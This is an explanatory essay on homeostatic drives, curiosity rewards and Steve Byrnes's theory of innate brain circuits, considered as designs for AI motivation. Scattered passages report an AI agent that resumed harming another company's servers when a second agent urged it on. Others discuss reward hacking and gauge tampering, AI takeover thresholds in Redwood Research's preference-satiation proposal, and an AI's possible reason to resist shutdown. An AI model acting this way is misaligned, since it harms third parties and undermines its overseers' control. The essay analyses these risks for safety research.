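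Suppose a homeostatic agent has a set point of 100 paperclips, a drive equal to the squared distance from that number, and a reward equal to the reduction in drive. The first paperclip earns 10,000 − 9,801 = 199 points, the fiftieth earns 101 and the hundredth earns 1. The next one loses 1 point. Because the agent gains less from each paperclip as it nears 100, it also has less reason to take the materials from anyone.

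Having several set points discourages the agent from sacrificing everything to one aim. If the agent also has to maintain its factory's power reserve, being 10 units short on one variable adds 100 to the drive, while being 5 units short on each adds only 50. An agent that can move resources between the two will try to keep both reasonably close to their targets.

The argument works best for goals that have a natural stopping point, such as restocking spare parts or heating a building to a set temperature. It is harder to say how many medical discoveries would be enough. A designer could set a target for this month's work instead, but would give up some useful results.

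In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, gives a different reason for using hunger as a model. In brains, a small set of wants keeps control over a much larger cognitive system, and he thinks AI safety should learn from this. He distinguishes knowing from caring. A system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. A thermometer and a thermostat both register that a room is cold, but only the thermostat responds. Zador's example of knowing without caring is an OpenAI agent that objected in writing to harming another company's servers, then went back to work when a second agent urged it on.

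This definition is easy to test because it doesn't depend on whether the agent feels anything. It also makes caring a matter of degree, since the agent's objection may have briefly held it back before the other agent persuaded it. A trained refusal also counts as caring for as long as it works. Hunger would add durability, because it is much harder to talk an animal out of being hungry. Like the methods that protect trained weights, durability helps only if the designer has chosen the right wants.

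### Tests in simulations and language models

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews versions of the theory in which a deep neural network learns the policy. In one set of simulations, agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating their internal state, because they had to find food. Having several needs makes exploration harder than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because an agent that has found water has to keep using that source while it looks for food. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the same approach to eating over longer periods.

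Yoshida and colleagues consider it an advantage that such agents don't rely on a reward from outside their own bodies. But a designer still has to decide what to reward by choosing the internal variables, their set points and the shape of the drive. Learning to stay fed is also much easier than learning to stay within limits while doing someone else's work.

Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested something closer to that in their BioBlue experiments, which asked language models to keep one or more variables in balance in simple text simulations. The models often did well at first. Later, some began to maximize a variable, or pursued one target and neglected the rest, and they usually didn't recover. They had managed the task earlier in the same run, so they probably didn't fail because they misunderstood the instructions. In Zador's terms, the problem seems to have been in caring about the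 target rather than knowing it.

BioBlue put the targets in the instructions and kept the models' weights fixed, so it didn't test homeostatic reward. The results still show that describing a set point to a model is a poor substitute for building one into it. The experiments date from 2025, and newer models may keep to their targets for longer.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tests a drive with no set point and no reward. A small controller, with twenty adjustable numbers in the versions that use sensors, steers a simulated body around a virtual Petri dish containing food until an internal clock runs out. The clock runs twenty times more slowly near the food. When it runs out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the same body, so controllers that keep the body near food tend to leave more descendants.

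In the first of three simulated worlds, a weak guidance signal pushed the body roughly towards the food. Selection produced controllers that pushed backward almost constantly, rather than steering with their sensors as Shkolnikov had expected. The backward push kept the body too slow to turn and, combined with the guidance, held it just inside the feeding zone. A fixed push with no sensing did equally well, and a steering controller that Shkolnikov built by hand did better than both.

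Shkolnikov then made the guidance signal out of date, so the trick no longer worked reliably. The controllers began to use their food sensor, and the share of time they spent near the food rose from 3.4% to between 68% and 86%. In the third world, the left and right food sensors swapped partway through. A controller that could no longer change steered away from the food, while a population that was still evolving learned the new arrangement.

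These controllers are tiny, and Shkolnikov's larger proposal, to let such a drive direct a language model, remains untested. The backward push is still a difficulty for the homeostatic argument. An agent can completely satisfy the condition of being near the food, and once inside the zone it gains nothing more by getting closer. That limit didn't make the controllers satisfy the condition in the way the designer intended.

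### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

AI systems may also develop preferences that nobody intended. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that developers should satisfy some of them. Its main candidate is an AI's desire for a high score. Developers could give the AI the highest score after every task unless they caught it undermining their control. They could even do this by calculating a training update that they never apply to the deployed model. They would add a small bonus for good work so that the AI kept trying.

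The post compares such preferences to human hunger, which isn't a moral motive but is compatible with being a good person. Most people would still lie, cheat or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people can eat without doing so. A hungry dog may work harder for a trainer who holds the food, but it is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when it has found a spilled bag of treats. Redwood Research is concerned about a similar case, in which AI systems do safety research too complicated for people to check and could get a high score without doing the work properly.

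To find out how much payment is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice on real tasks between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome the AI wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. They would adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. If all the AI's unintended preferences are for cheap outcomes like this, and it fully trusts the developers to pay, it should attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 99%. If it thinks there is only an 80% chance that they will keep paying, the threshold falls to about 79%, so the developers' record of keeping such promises matters a great deal.

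Redwood Research is open about the limits of the proposal:

- Some preferences are expensive or dangerous to satisfy, such as a wish to influence the deployed model's weights or to shape the distant future.
- Satisfying the cheap preferences could leave the dangerous ones in charge. If an AI is 90% interested in its score and 10% interested in power, a guaranteed score leaves it free to concentrate on power, although it would still risk losing its payment if caught.
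- An AI that already has its high score may put less effort into its work.
- A system vastly more powerful than humanity could still take over.

The hardest part may be learning what the AI wants. In the post's two trials of the procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one trial it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for completing the task, and in the other it refused to choose. Two trials can't show whether the model has such preferences, or whether it would report them if it did.

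The analogy with hunger also depends on whether the AI wants a limited amount of reward. A meal satisfies an animal because the animal wants only so much food. An AI that wants a high score on its current task can be satisfied in the same way. An AI that wants as many high scores as possible, across as many tasks as possible, would value each new score as much as the last, so no reward would satisfy it for long.

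### Extreme steps towards a modest goal

The paperclip example assumed that the agent was certain it had its 100 paperclips and would keep them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a thief takes them all. The expected drive is then 0.01 × 100² = 100, the same as if 10 paperclips were missing. A lock that cuts the risk to 0.1% is worth 90 points, compared with 1 point for the hundredth paperclip. The agent might then add a guard and a second warehouse. Bounding the reward doesn't limit how much the agent does, because some doubt always remains that it can act to reduce.

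The squared drive, which made the hungry animal avoid gambles, makes this problem worse because it penalises rare disasters heavily. Anticipation makes it worse too, because a homeostatic agent may act long before anything goes wrong. Yoshida and colleagues also note that such an agent may accept a larger error for a while if this reduces the total later, much as a fever raises body temperature while the body fights an infection. An observer who saw the agent move away from its set point couldn't easily tell whether the move was sensible or dangerous.

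In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent that started 30 units from its set point and explored freely never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million trials. Each action moved the agent by only one unit, so it had time to discover that it was going the wrong way. The result is less reassuring for AI systems that can delete a database or spend a company's money, because they can do a lot of damage in one step.

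Designers can reduce the incentive for extreme precautions by treating a range of levels as good enough, or by penalizing effort and side effects. If hiring a guard carries a penalty of 100 points, the agent won't hire one to gain 90. Penalties work only for effort and side effects that the designer has thought of and the agent measures correctly. The agent could also reduce its drive by tampering with its gauge so that it always shows 100 paperclips, which is a form of wireheading.

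Kiefer (2025) objects to the whole comparison with animals, arguing that simulated agents lack real motivation because nothing is at stake for them. An animal that ignores its hunger eventually dies, but when a simulated agent's energy falls to zero, a number changes and the computer keeps running. Kiefer argues that we should ask whether such a system values anything at all before asking whether it shares our values.

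This matters less than it might seem for predicting what a system will do. A chess program has nothing at stake and still defends its king, and by Zador's definition a system cares whenever a fact changes its behaviour. The objection is stronger when applied to durability, because an animal's body keeps producing hunger whatever the animal has learned or been told, whereas a number in a program affects behaviour only as far as its designers and training make it. Giving an AI system something real to lose might make its motivation more like an animal's, but it would also give the system a reason to resist being switched off.

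## Novelty, curiosity and rewards for learning

A rat that has eaten its fill will still explore a maze it has never seen. Engineers try to get similar behaviour from artificial agents with an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes for itself instead of receiving it for a task. The most common versions reward novelty or learning, and some developers now use them to train language models.

### Dopamine neurons and new sounds

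In 1997 Jon Horvitz and colleagues played unfamiliar sounds to a cat while recording from its dopamine neurons. The neurons fired a burst and then dipped below their usual rate. They kept responding this way for many trials, even though a sound that never leads to food shouldn't cause a reward prediction error.

Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, read such responses as a bonus for exploring. They add a term to the temporal-difference error, which they write without discounting:

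```
error = r + novelty + V(next) - V(now)
```

Suppose novelty acts as a bonus added to reward, and a sound's bonus is 1/n on the n-th trial. If the sound comes at unpredictable times and nothing follows it, the reward prediction error is 1 on the first trial, 0.5 on the second and 0.04 on the twenty-fifth. A bonus like this leads an animal to visit a new place several times, so it can find out what different actions do there. But if the bonus fades too slowly, the animal keeps returning to places where there is nothing useful.

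A *shaping bonus* avoids this problem. It gives each situation a potential φ, which is high for new situations, and adds only the change in potential:

```
error = r + φ(next) - φ(now) + V(next) - V(now)
```

If a shaping bonus assigns a new room a potential of 1 and the corridor outside a potential of 0, entering the room adds 1 to the prediction error and leaving subtracts 1. These changes cancel over a round trip, so the bonus gives the rat no lasting reason to prefer the room. A shaping bonus therefore affects only how the rat learns, whereas a novelty bonus also affects what the rat wants while the bonus lasts.

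We can't tell from the cat recordings which kind of bonus the brain uses. A shaping bonus should produce the dip on the first trial and a novelty bonus only after some learning, but the data don't show clearly how the dip developed. The responses might not be a bonus, either. Seitz and colleagues concluded from their experiments on backward conditioning that dopamine errors help animals learn about events in general. If so, a surprising sound should trigger them even without a bonus.

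### Paying to know sooner

People also give up money for information they can't use. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) ran a lottery in which each round paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal odds. While participants waited for the result, five cards turned over one at a time. Participants could choose either cards with random colours or cards whose majority colour revealed the result. The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted only if the participant won. At the highest price, choosing them cut the expected payout from 10 cents to 7.5.

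The 40 people in the first experiment chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings on average. A second experiment with another 40 people gave almost the same figures, and people chose the informative cards slightly less often when the cards turned over more slowly. Bennett and colleagues attribute the choices to a dislike of staying uncertain. A model with a penalty for uncertainty fitted 37 of the first 40 people better than one in which information was worth only what it could earn.

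This motive differs from an attraction to novelty. The preference for informative cards didn't change significantly over seven blocks of trials, even though the cards had become familiar.

Other studies found that people and animals would accept pain or less food to learn an outcome early. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants accepted strong pain in nearly half of trials to learn the result of a coin flip early. Pigeons seem to prefer an option that gives two pellets on average and signals the outcome in advance over a guaranteed three pellets, according to *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*. Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026), in *Why do we seek information about the future?*, suggest that organisms value information because it is useful in many ways in nature. An animal that always seeks information will occasionally waste effort in a laboratory,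 where the experimenter has made the information useless.

### Three formulas for curiosity

Engineers have turned curiosity into a reward in several ways. Three of them are:

```
prediction error:             reward = (predicted observation - actual observation)²
learning progress:            reward = error before learning - error after learning
random network distillation:  reward = (predictor's output - random network's output)²
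```

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed versions of the first two in 1991. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner developed the idea of learning progress further in robotics work published in 2007.

An agent rewarded for prediction error seeks out whatever it can't yet predict, so it may keep returning to something it can never learn to predict. Researchers call this the *noisy television problem*. Suppose an agent can visit either a room with a pattern it can learn or a screen that turns black (0) or white (1) at random. In the room, its squared error starts at 1 and halves with each visit. At the screen, its best guess is always 0.5, so its squared error is always 0.25. After three visits to the room, the screen therefore gives the larger reward.

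| Visit | Room: error reward | Room: progress reward | Screen: error reward | Screen: progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total after 1,000 visits | 2 | 1 | 250 | 0 |

From the fourth visit on, the error-seeking agent gets more reward from the screen than from the room, and the screen's reward never runs out. The progress-seeking agent gets no reward from the screen because its predictions there don't improve.

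Progress is harder to measure than this example suggests. If the screen showed many shades of grey, the error would jump from one look to the next, and an agent that compared only two errors would often mistake noise for progress. It has to average the errors over many visits, which takes a lot of time and computation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration near noisy screens as an open problem, and proposes a new learning-progress reward inspired by evidence that people monitor their own progress as they explore.

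### Random network distillation and Montezuma's Revenge

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) changed what the agent has to predict. They took a neural network with random weights, left it untrained, and trained a second network to predict its output for each game screen. Suppose the random network outputs 0.3 and −0.7 for a screen, and the second network predicts 0.1 and −0.3. The reward is the sum of the squared errors, 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. As the agent sees similar screens again, the second network's predictions improve and the reward falls towards zero.

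The random network's output is meaningless, but it is always the same for the same screen, so the agent can learn to predict it. In the black-and-white example, the agent would soon learn the output for both pictures, and its reward would fade. Random static would keep rewarding it for longer, because 100 black or white pixels can form about 10³⁰ patterns. The networks' input also matters, because a position can become familiar while its pixels keep changing. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests the method with either the agent's position or the pixels as input, in a grid where half the cells show random pixels.

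Burda and colleagues tested their method on Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player collects keys and avoids traps in a series of rooms. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, so an agent that acts at random rarely finds any. They added the curiosity reward to the game score and got these average results:

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
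| Agent with random network distillation | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 |
| Agent with no curiosity reward | 2,497 | 0 | 105 |
| Agent with a prediction-error reward | 400 | 1,712 | 33 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 |

According to Burda and colleagues, their method was the first to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most of their training runs covered nearly two billion frames, or about a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The agent tended to use keys as soon as it found them, although finishing the level requires saving two for the last doors.

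The prediction-error agent encountered a version of the noisy-television problem inside the game. The program sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. By the end of training, the agent was moving back and forth between two rooms.

When the researchers removed the game score from the reward, the agent still found more than half of the 24 rooms, and in one run it found 21. Curiosity can therefore be an aim in itself as well as a way to find other rewards.

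### Curiosity bonuses for language models

A language model that earns reward for correct answers in mathematics may soon settle on a single approach and stop finding better ones. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, add a reward for answers that the model itself finds surprising:

```
surprise = average of -log(probability the model gave to each word)
reward   = r + ω * min(|r| / κ, α * surprise)
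```

Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the surprise, κ limits the bonus and ω sets its weight. If κ is 5 and ω is 1, the bonus for a correct answer with a reward of 1 can't exceed 0.2, however strange the wording. Without a limit, the model could get more reward by writing nonsense.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The bonus raised the average score from 48.2% to 50.6%. It added 2.5 percentage points on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition. That is less than one question on a set of 30. The main results have no error bars. Keeping ω constant throughout training left the average at 48.2%. The best schedule kept the bonus high early on and then dropped it abruptly.

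Under ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. With the bonus, it remained less confident in its wrong answers, because confident mistakes received a smaller bonus than uncertain ones.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to calling this curiosity. In their view, a curious agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions, improves those predictions, chooses actions it expects to learn from, and keeps what it has learned. Dai's bonus measures only how unusual an answer is by the model's own estimate. An agent studying a new material, for example, could propose many unusual experiments without any idea which would teach it most. This objection seems right, though it matters less in mathematics, where there is little outside world to investigate and the developer needs varied attempts.

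Amayuelas and colleagues consider WorldLLM, a 2025 system, closer to real curiosity. It writes hypotheses about its environment in plain language, revises them after each observation, and seeks out events that those hypotheses predict badly. A version that sought learning progress did worse, because progress was hard to estimate.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies random network distillation to language models by training separate "explorer" models with a novelty bonus. This raised the average mathematics score of a smaller Qwen model from 45.6% to 48.9%. Ordinary training with four times as many steps reached 47.3%. Adding a novelty bonus directly to the main reward made results worse.

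Other teams restrict the bonus to prevent reward hacking. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherent text. *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only in correct answers. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) does the same and limits the bonus to 20% of the maximum reward for correctness.

### One motive among several

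An animal's curiosity competes with hunger, fear and fatigue. A starving rat has less time for an interesting corner, and a rat that smells a cat may not leave its nest at all. In the pain experiment, people wanted the information less when it hurt more. In most artificial agents, curiosity is one extra term with a weight that a designer sets by hand. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the common form:

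```
reward = λ * intrinsic reward + (1 - λ) * task reward
```

Suppose an agent can either finish a task worth 1 or look at something with a novelty of 5. If λ is 0.1, the task is worth 0.9 and the novelty 0.5, so the agent works. If λ is 0.2, they are worth 0.8 and 1.0, so it explores. A small change in λ, which is set by hand, reverses the agent's priorities, and the formula doesn't adjust λ when the task becomes urgent or the surroundings become dangerous. Dai and colleagues lower their weight during training, but on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much the model still has to learn. Amayuelas and colleagues describe how to weigh curiosity against a language-model agent's task as an open problem.

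An older theory by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne could suggest a better design. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, Berlyne thought people seek an ideal level of arousal, exploring when it is too low and looking for answers when it is too high. An engineer could give an agent a set point for arousal, like those in homeostatic agents, so that it would have a reason to stop looking for more surprises when surrounded by them.

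### Leaving a curious agent to explore

Once the agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, a habit that would be worrying outside a game. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments may stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

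The curiosity reward also continued to count after "game over", so an agent that died lost only the time it took to play its way back. In the tests without a game score, this version explored more rooms than one whose curiosity reward ended with each game. An agent working on a company's servers, however, can't start again after a mistake. If its bonus for an action is 1 divided by the square root of the number of times it has taken that action, it gets 0.01 for listing files for the ten-thousandth time and 1 for deleting the backups for the first time.

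A curious agent might also make its own noisy television. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that gets a bonus for rarely seen observations and can either inspect the world or keep a random display running. If the agent plans at least 64 steps ahead, its best strategy is to never inspect the world. The display is harmless, but the agent learns nothing useful from it.

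Curiosity can make an agent safer when it leads the agent to check before acting. Bennett and colleagues mention a surgeon who orders a biopsy before deciding whether to operate. An agent that values information might read the documentation or ask a person before running an unfamiliar command. A progress-seeking agent would also lose interest in a hazard once it could predict what the hazard does, though it might have to trigger the hazard first.

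A curiosity bonus doesn't account for harm, so an agent with only that bonus is probably more dangerous to leave exploring where it can do lasting damage than in a game or a mathematics problem, where the main risk is wasted training. A designer could limit the bonus to actions that only observe, rewarding a biopsy but not experimental surgery. However, the agent would then have less reason to run experiments, which are often the only way to find out what causes what.

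## Innate circuits that train the rest of the brain

Hunger, fear and curiosity steer an animal towards learning some things rather than others. But people also react strongly to things that no innate circuit could recognise by sight or smell. They laugh at jokes about tax inspections, although nobody is born knowing what a tax inspection is. The brain must somehow connect innate reactions to ideas that a person learns years later. Steve Byrnes has proposed how it does this, and he thinks the designers of some future AI systems will face the same problem.

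### A learner and a teacher in one brain

In *Two subsystems*, part of an online series he revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part must learn before it is useful. The *learning subsystem*, which becomes useful only with experience, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It runs reflexes and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

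Even in a learning subsystem that starts nearly empty, genes specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns. Experience has to provide the content. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, another part of the series, compares such a subsystem to a neural network with random weights.

Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to "business logic", the part of a company's software that applies specific rules, such as which forms to attach to a Californian tax return. The brain's rules include "when cold, get goosebumps" and a list of muscles to contract to vomit. Some circuits in the steering subsystem can change a little. For example, one in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive after it has won many fights. Byrnes regards this circuit as a counter with perhaps one adjustable parameter, whereas the cortex has an enormous number.

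The division resembles the "triune brain", a theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a rational cortex sits on top of an emotional layer and a reptilian one. Neuroscientists have since rejected that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers. Byrnes's version doesn't require one part to be older than the other. He also doesn't think the two parts compete. In his view, a hunger striker's desire for freedom comes from innate drives, just as the desire to eat does, though people might describe the striker as using reason to overcome instinct.

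### Why genes can't point to a friend

Mice run away from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it is often a bird. A detector in the brainstem connects directly to a circuit that makes the mouse run. The visual cortex may also learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but the genes can't specify which of its neurons will do so, so they can't wire those neurons to the escape circuit. Byrnes thinks this is why the steering subsystem does its own sensory processing. For vision, it uses the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain.

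These senses can detect a looming shape, a sweet taste or something roughly like a face, but not a friend or a joke. A person's idea of a particular friend is a pattern of activity that their cortex learned, and it involves different neurons in every brain. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* treats this as a version of the *symbol grounding problem*, which is how to connect symbols to the things they stand for. Saying that the brain learns the connection isn't enough, because a learning rule needs an error signal, and the source of that signal also has to be explained.

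Byrnes admits that the problem might have no solution within his model. In that case, his assumption that the cortex learns from scratch is probably wrong. If people were born with a concept of a friend at a fixed place in the brain, genes could specify its connections.

### How a joke could reach the brainstem

Many biologists think that laughter evolved as a signal that a fight is only play, much like a dog's play bow. Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit applies roughly this rule:

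```
if   there is some evidence of danger
and  there is stronger evidence of safety
and  the situation is social
then laugh, and feel safer and more energetic
```

When a father tickles his baby, the baby gets evidence of danger from the quick hands on its belly and evidence of safety from the familiar voice and gentle handling, without needing to understand the game.

What Byrnes calls a *Thought Assessor* could extend this reaction to learned ideas. It is a small predictor, probably in the striatum or a related area, and it works like this:

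1. It receives signals from many neurons in the cortex, whatever they happen to represent.
2. From these signals, it predicts what one particular innate circuit is about to do, such as start laughter.
3. A moment later the circuit either starts laughter or doesn't, and the difference between the prediction and the outcome corrects the predictor.
4. The prediction also travels to the steering subsystem along a connection that the genes do specify.

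Suppose the baby's cortex has one pattern of activity for wiggling fingers and another for the sofa. Each has a weight, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of the patterns that are active. After each occasion, every active weight moves by half the error. The baby is sometimes tickled on the sofa and sometimes just sits there:

| Occasion | Prediction | Laughter | Weight of "fingers" afterwards | Weight of "sofa" afterwards |
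|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickled on the sofa | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only sitting there | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Tickled on the sofa | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Only sitting there | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| After many of both | 1 when tickled, 0 when not | as predicted | 1 | 0 |

The predictor learned to use the signal for "wiggling fingers" because it came just before laughter, and it learned to ignore the sofa. The genes therefore didn't need to specify where the cortex would store "wiggling fingers".

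Now the father wiggles his fingers in the air. The baby's skin registers no touch, but the prediction is close to 1. If the steering subsystem accepts the prediction, the baby laughs before the tickle. Later, just remembering the game might activate enough of the same cortical neurons to make the baby giggle.

The steering subsystem must also be able to overrule a prediction. Suppose the weight of "fingers" is 0.8. If the innate circuit always copied the prediction, the outcome would also be 0.8, the error would be 0, and the child would laugh at wiggling fingers forever. If the father stops tickling and the circuit eventually overrules the prediction with a 0, the error is −0.8 and the weight drops to 0.4. Byrnes describes a similar sequence for a small child who is afraid of a stranger. After the fear has continued for a while and nothing bad has happened, the innate circuits switch to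 a relaxed state, and the predictor then learns that this person is safe.

A joke can involve several Thought Assessors at once. Suppose a friend says with a straight face that the tax office has picked you for an inspection, and then grins. One Assessor signals danger because it has learned that tax inspections come before a racing heart, while another signals safety because it has learned that this friend's grin comes before calm. The laughter circuit receives only these two signals. If they arrive close together and the safety signal is stronger, the rule applies and you laugh.

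This also suggests why some escapes aren't funny. A pedestrian who has just nearly been hit by a car knows the danger is over, but their heart is still pounding, so the innate circuits receive little evidence of safety. Byrnes has since suggested that a single thought can rarely signal both danger and safety. If so, humour would depend on moving quickly from one interpretation to another, as older incongruity theories also hold.

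### Hundreds of critics instead of one

Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, for responses such as crying, goosebumps and running from a predator. One predicts *valence*, or how good a thought is overall, and corresponds to the critic in the earlier sections. The brain keeps a thought with high valence, which can then guide action, but drops one with low valence and tries another. Someone who thinks of going to the gym and then of going to a café compares the two this way. Rats seem to do something similar at a fork in a maze, where activity in the hippocampus represents one route and then the other.

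Having many predictors could explain the salt experiment, in which rats short of sodium rushed to a lever they had learned to avoid. The valence prediction for the lever was still bad, but another Thought Assessor predicted the taste of salt. The innate circuits, which also registered the sodium shortage, could then overrule the bad valence.

The steering subsystem could also control when a Thought Assessor learns. Goslings follow whatever suitable object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is normally their mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in the midbrain trains a "mother" predictor during those hours and then permanently stops correcting it. Afterwards, the predictor can distinguish the gosling's own mother from other geese, which the crude detector couldn't do.

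But if the corrections stop while the cortex keeps learning, the neurons that used to represent "mother" may come to represent something else, and a predictor that no longer learns would become less accurate. An AI system that learns quickly would have the same problem. A predictor that responded to kindness early in training might later respond to something else if it stopped learning, while one that continued to learn could pick up new mistakes.

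### Cell types, flies and tickled rats

Nobody has identified the laughter circuit that Byrnes describes. Asterisk reports that researchers have found laughter circuits by tickling rats, but in *A Theory of Laughter* Byrnes writes that the neurons he has in mind have probably never been studied. The two statements may refer to different parts of the process. A Gresham College lecture describes brainstem areas that coordinate the sounds, breathing and facial movements of laughter. These areas may not be the ones that determine when to laugh, so finding them only weakly supports Byrnes's rule.

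The broader division has better evidence. In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain that classify cells by which genes are active. They found thousands of cell types, with the greatest variety of neurons deep in the brain rather than in the cortex. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, attribute this to the different jobs of the two subsystems. A learning region can grow by adding more copies of the same few types of neuron, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network. A steering region needs a new circuit for each new task. Even swallowing takes dozens of muscles moving in a precise sequence, timed so that food doesn't enter the airway.

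They compare the number of cell types with the number of neurons across regions, using a power law:

```
number of cell types = constant * (number of neurons)^b
```

The exponent b is below 1 in learning regions and above 1 in steering regions. As a made-up example, if b is 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons has about 1.6 times as many cell types. If b is 1.2, it has about 16 times as many.

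This is good evidence that the deep regions contain many specialised circuits, but it doesn't show that those circuits train the cortex. A brain with many separate reflexes and no Thought Assessors could have the same pattern. The paper also isn't an independent test of Byrnes's idea, because Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the division and helping during the writing. It is a preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed.

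Stimulation experiments come closer to showing what the deep circuits do. According to Chen and Macosko, activating particular groups of cells in rodents can cause thirst, itching or nausea. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has led to despair, shame and extreme generosity. Shame normally depends on learned ideas about other people, so producing it by stimulation fits the claim that learned ideas trigger innate reactions. The human results come from individual medical cases, and the current may also have affected neighbouring tissue or fibres that run to the cortex.

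Fruit flies provide evidence that a brain can have many training signals. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the *mushroom body*, a centre for learned associations. Each compartment could therefore learn to predict something different, as Thought Assessors would. Smell signals also reach a separate region, the lateral horn, which fits Byrnes's expectation that innate and learned reactions need separate sensory pathways. But a fly's brain is very different from ours, and wiring alone doesn't show what each compartment predicts.

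A computer model from 2012 supports the idea that simple innate cues can teach complicated concepts. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman gave their system a detector for events in which one object makes another move, and the system labelled the mover as a likely hand. It also had a face detector. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the system could use the hands and faces it found to learn to detect where people were looking. The model shows that this kind of training can work, but not that babies use it.

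The Asterisk essay is by Adam Marblestone, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper on the brain's many cost functions. He calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it would require large brain-mapping projects. He is still optimistic, and answers Sutton's bitter lesson with a "sweet lesson" from neuroscience, that brains contain built-in systems that train them and that AI researchers should study how those systems work. On present evidence, it's reasonable to believe that innate circuits help train the cortex, but much less certain that they do so through Thought Assessors.

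### Does the cortex start empty?

Many scientists reject the assumption behind Byrnes's model. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think that the mind has many innate specialised parts. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thinking as a kind of program also treat more of it as innate than Byrnes does. Other researchers compare evolution to pretraining, which would make the cortex at birth resemble a partly trained network. In 2019 Anthony Zador argued that much of animal behaviour comes from wiring encoded in the genome rather than from learning. Byrnes replies that Zador's paper treats the brain as a whole and doesn't consider whether the cortex might differ from the brainstem.

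Byrnes gives several arguments for an empty start. The largely uniform structure of the cortex makes sense if each part learns its job from the signals it receives. Some fine-scale wiring also seems random. Genetically identical flies differ in the connections of their mushroom bodies, so whatever receives the output must learn what it means. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion *granule cells*, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, while the genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. That is under a fifth of a bit per cell, far too little to specify each connection.

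The last argument rules out only a wiring diagram that lists every connection. A short genetic rule can produce a large and useful structure, just as a few lines of code can draw a detailed pattern. Random connections in the cerebellum are also weak evidence about whether some areas of the cortex start with a rough template for faces or speech.

It's difficult to test this directly in newborn babies. For decades researchers have disputed whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may just be reacting to something interesting. Even when a behaviour is real, the brainstem might produce it without the cortex. By three months a baby has had about four million waking seconds to learn, and Byrnes allows that learning may start in the womb. Kittens that have never opened their eyes already have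 cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. The cortex could have learned this from waves of activity that the retina produces before the eyes open, so these cells aren't clear evidence against Byrnes.

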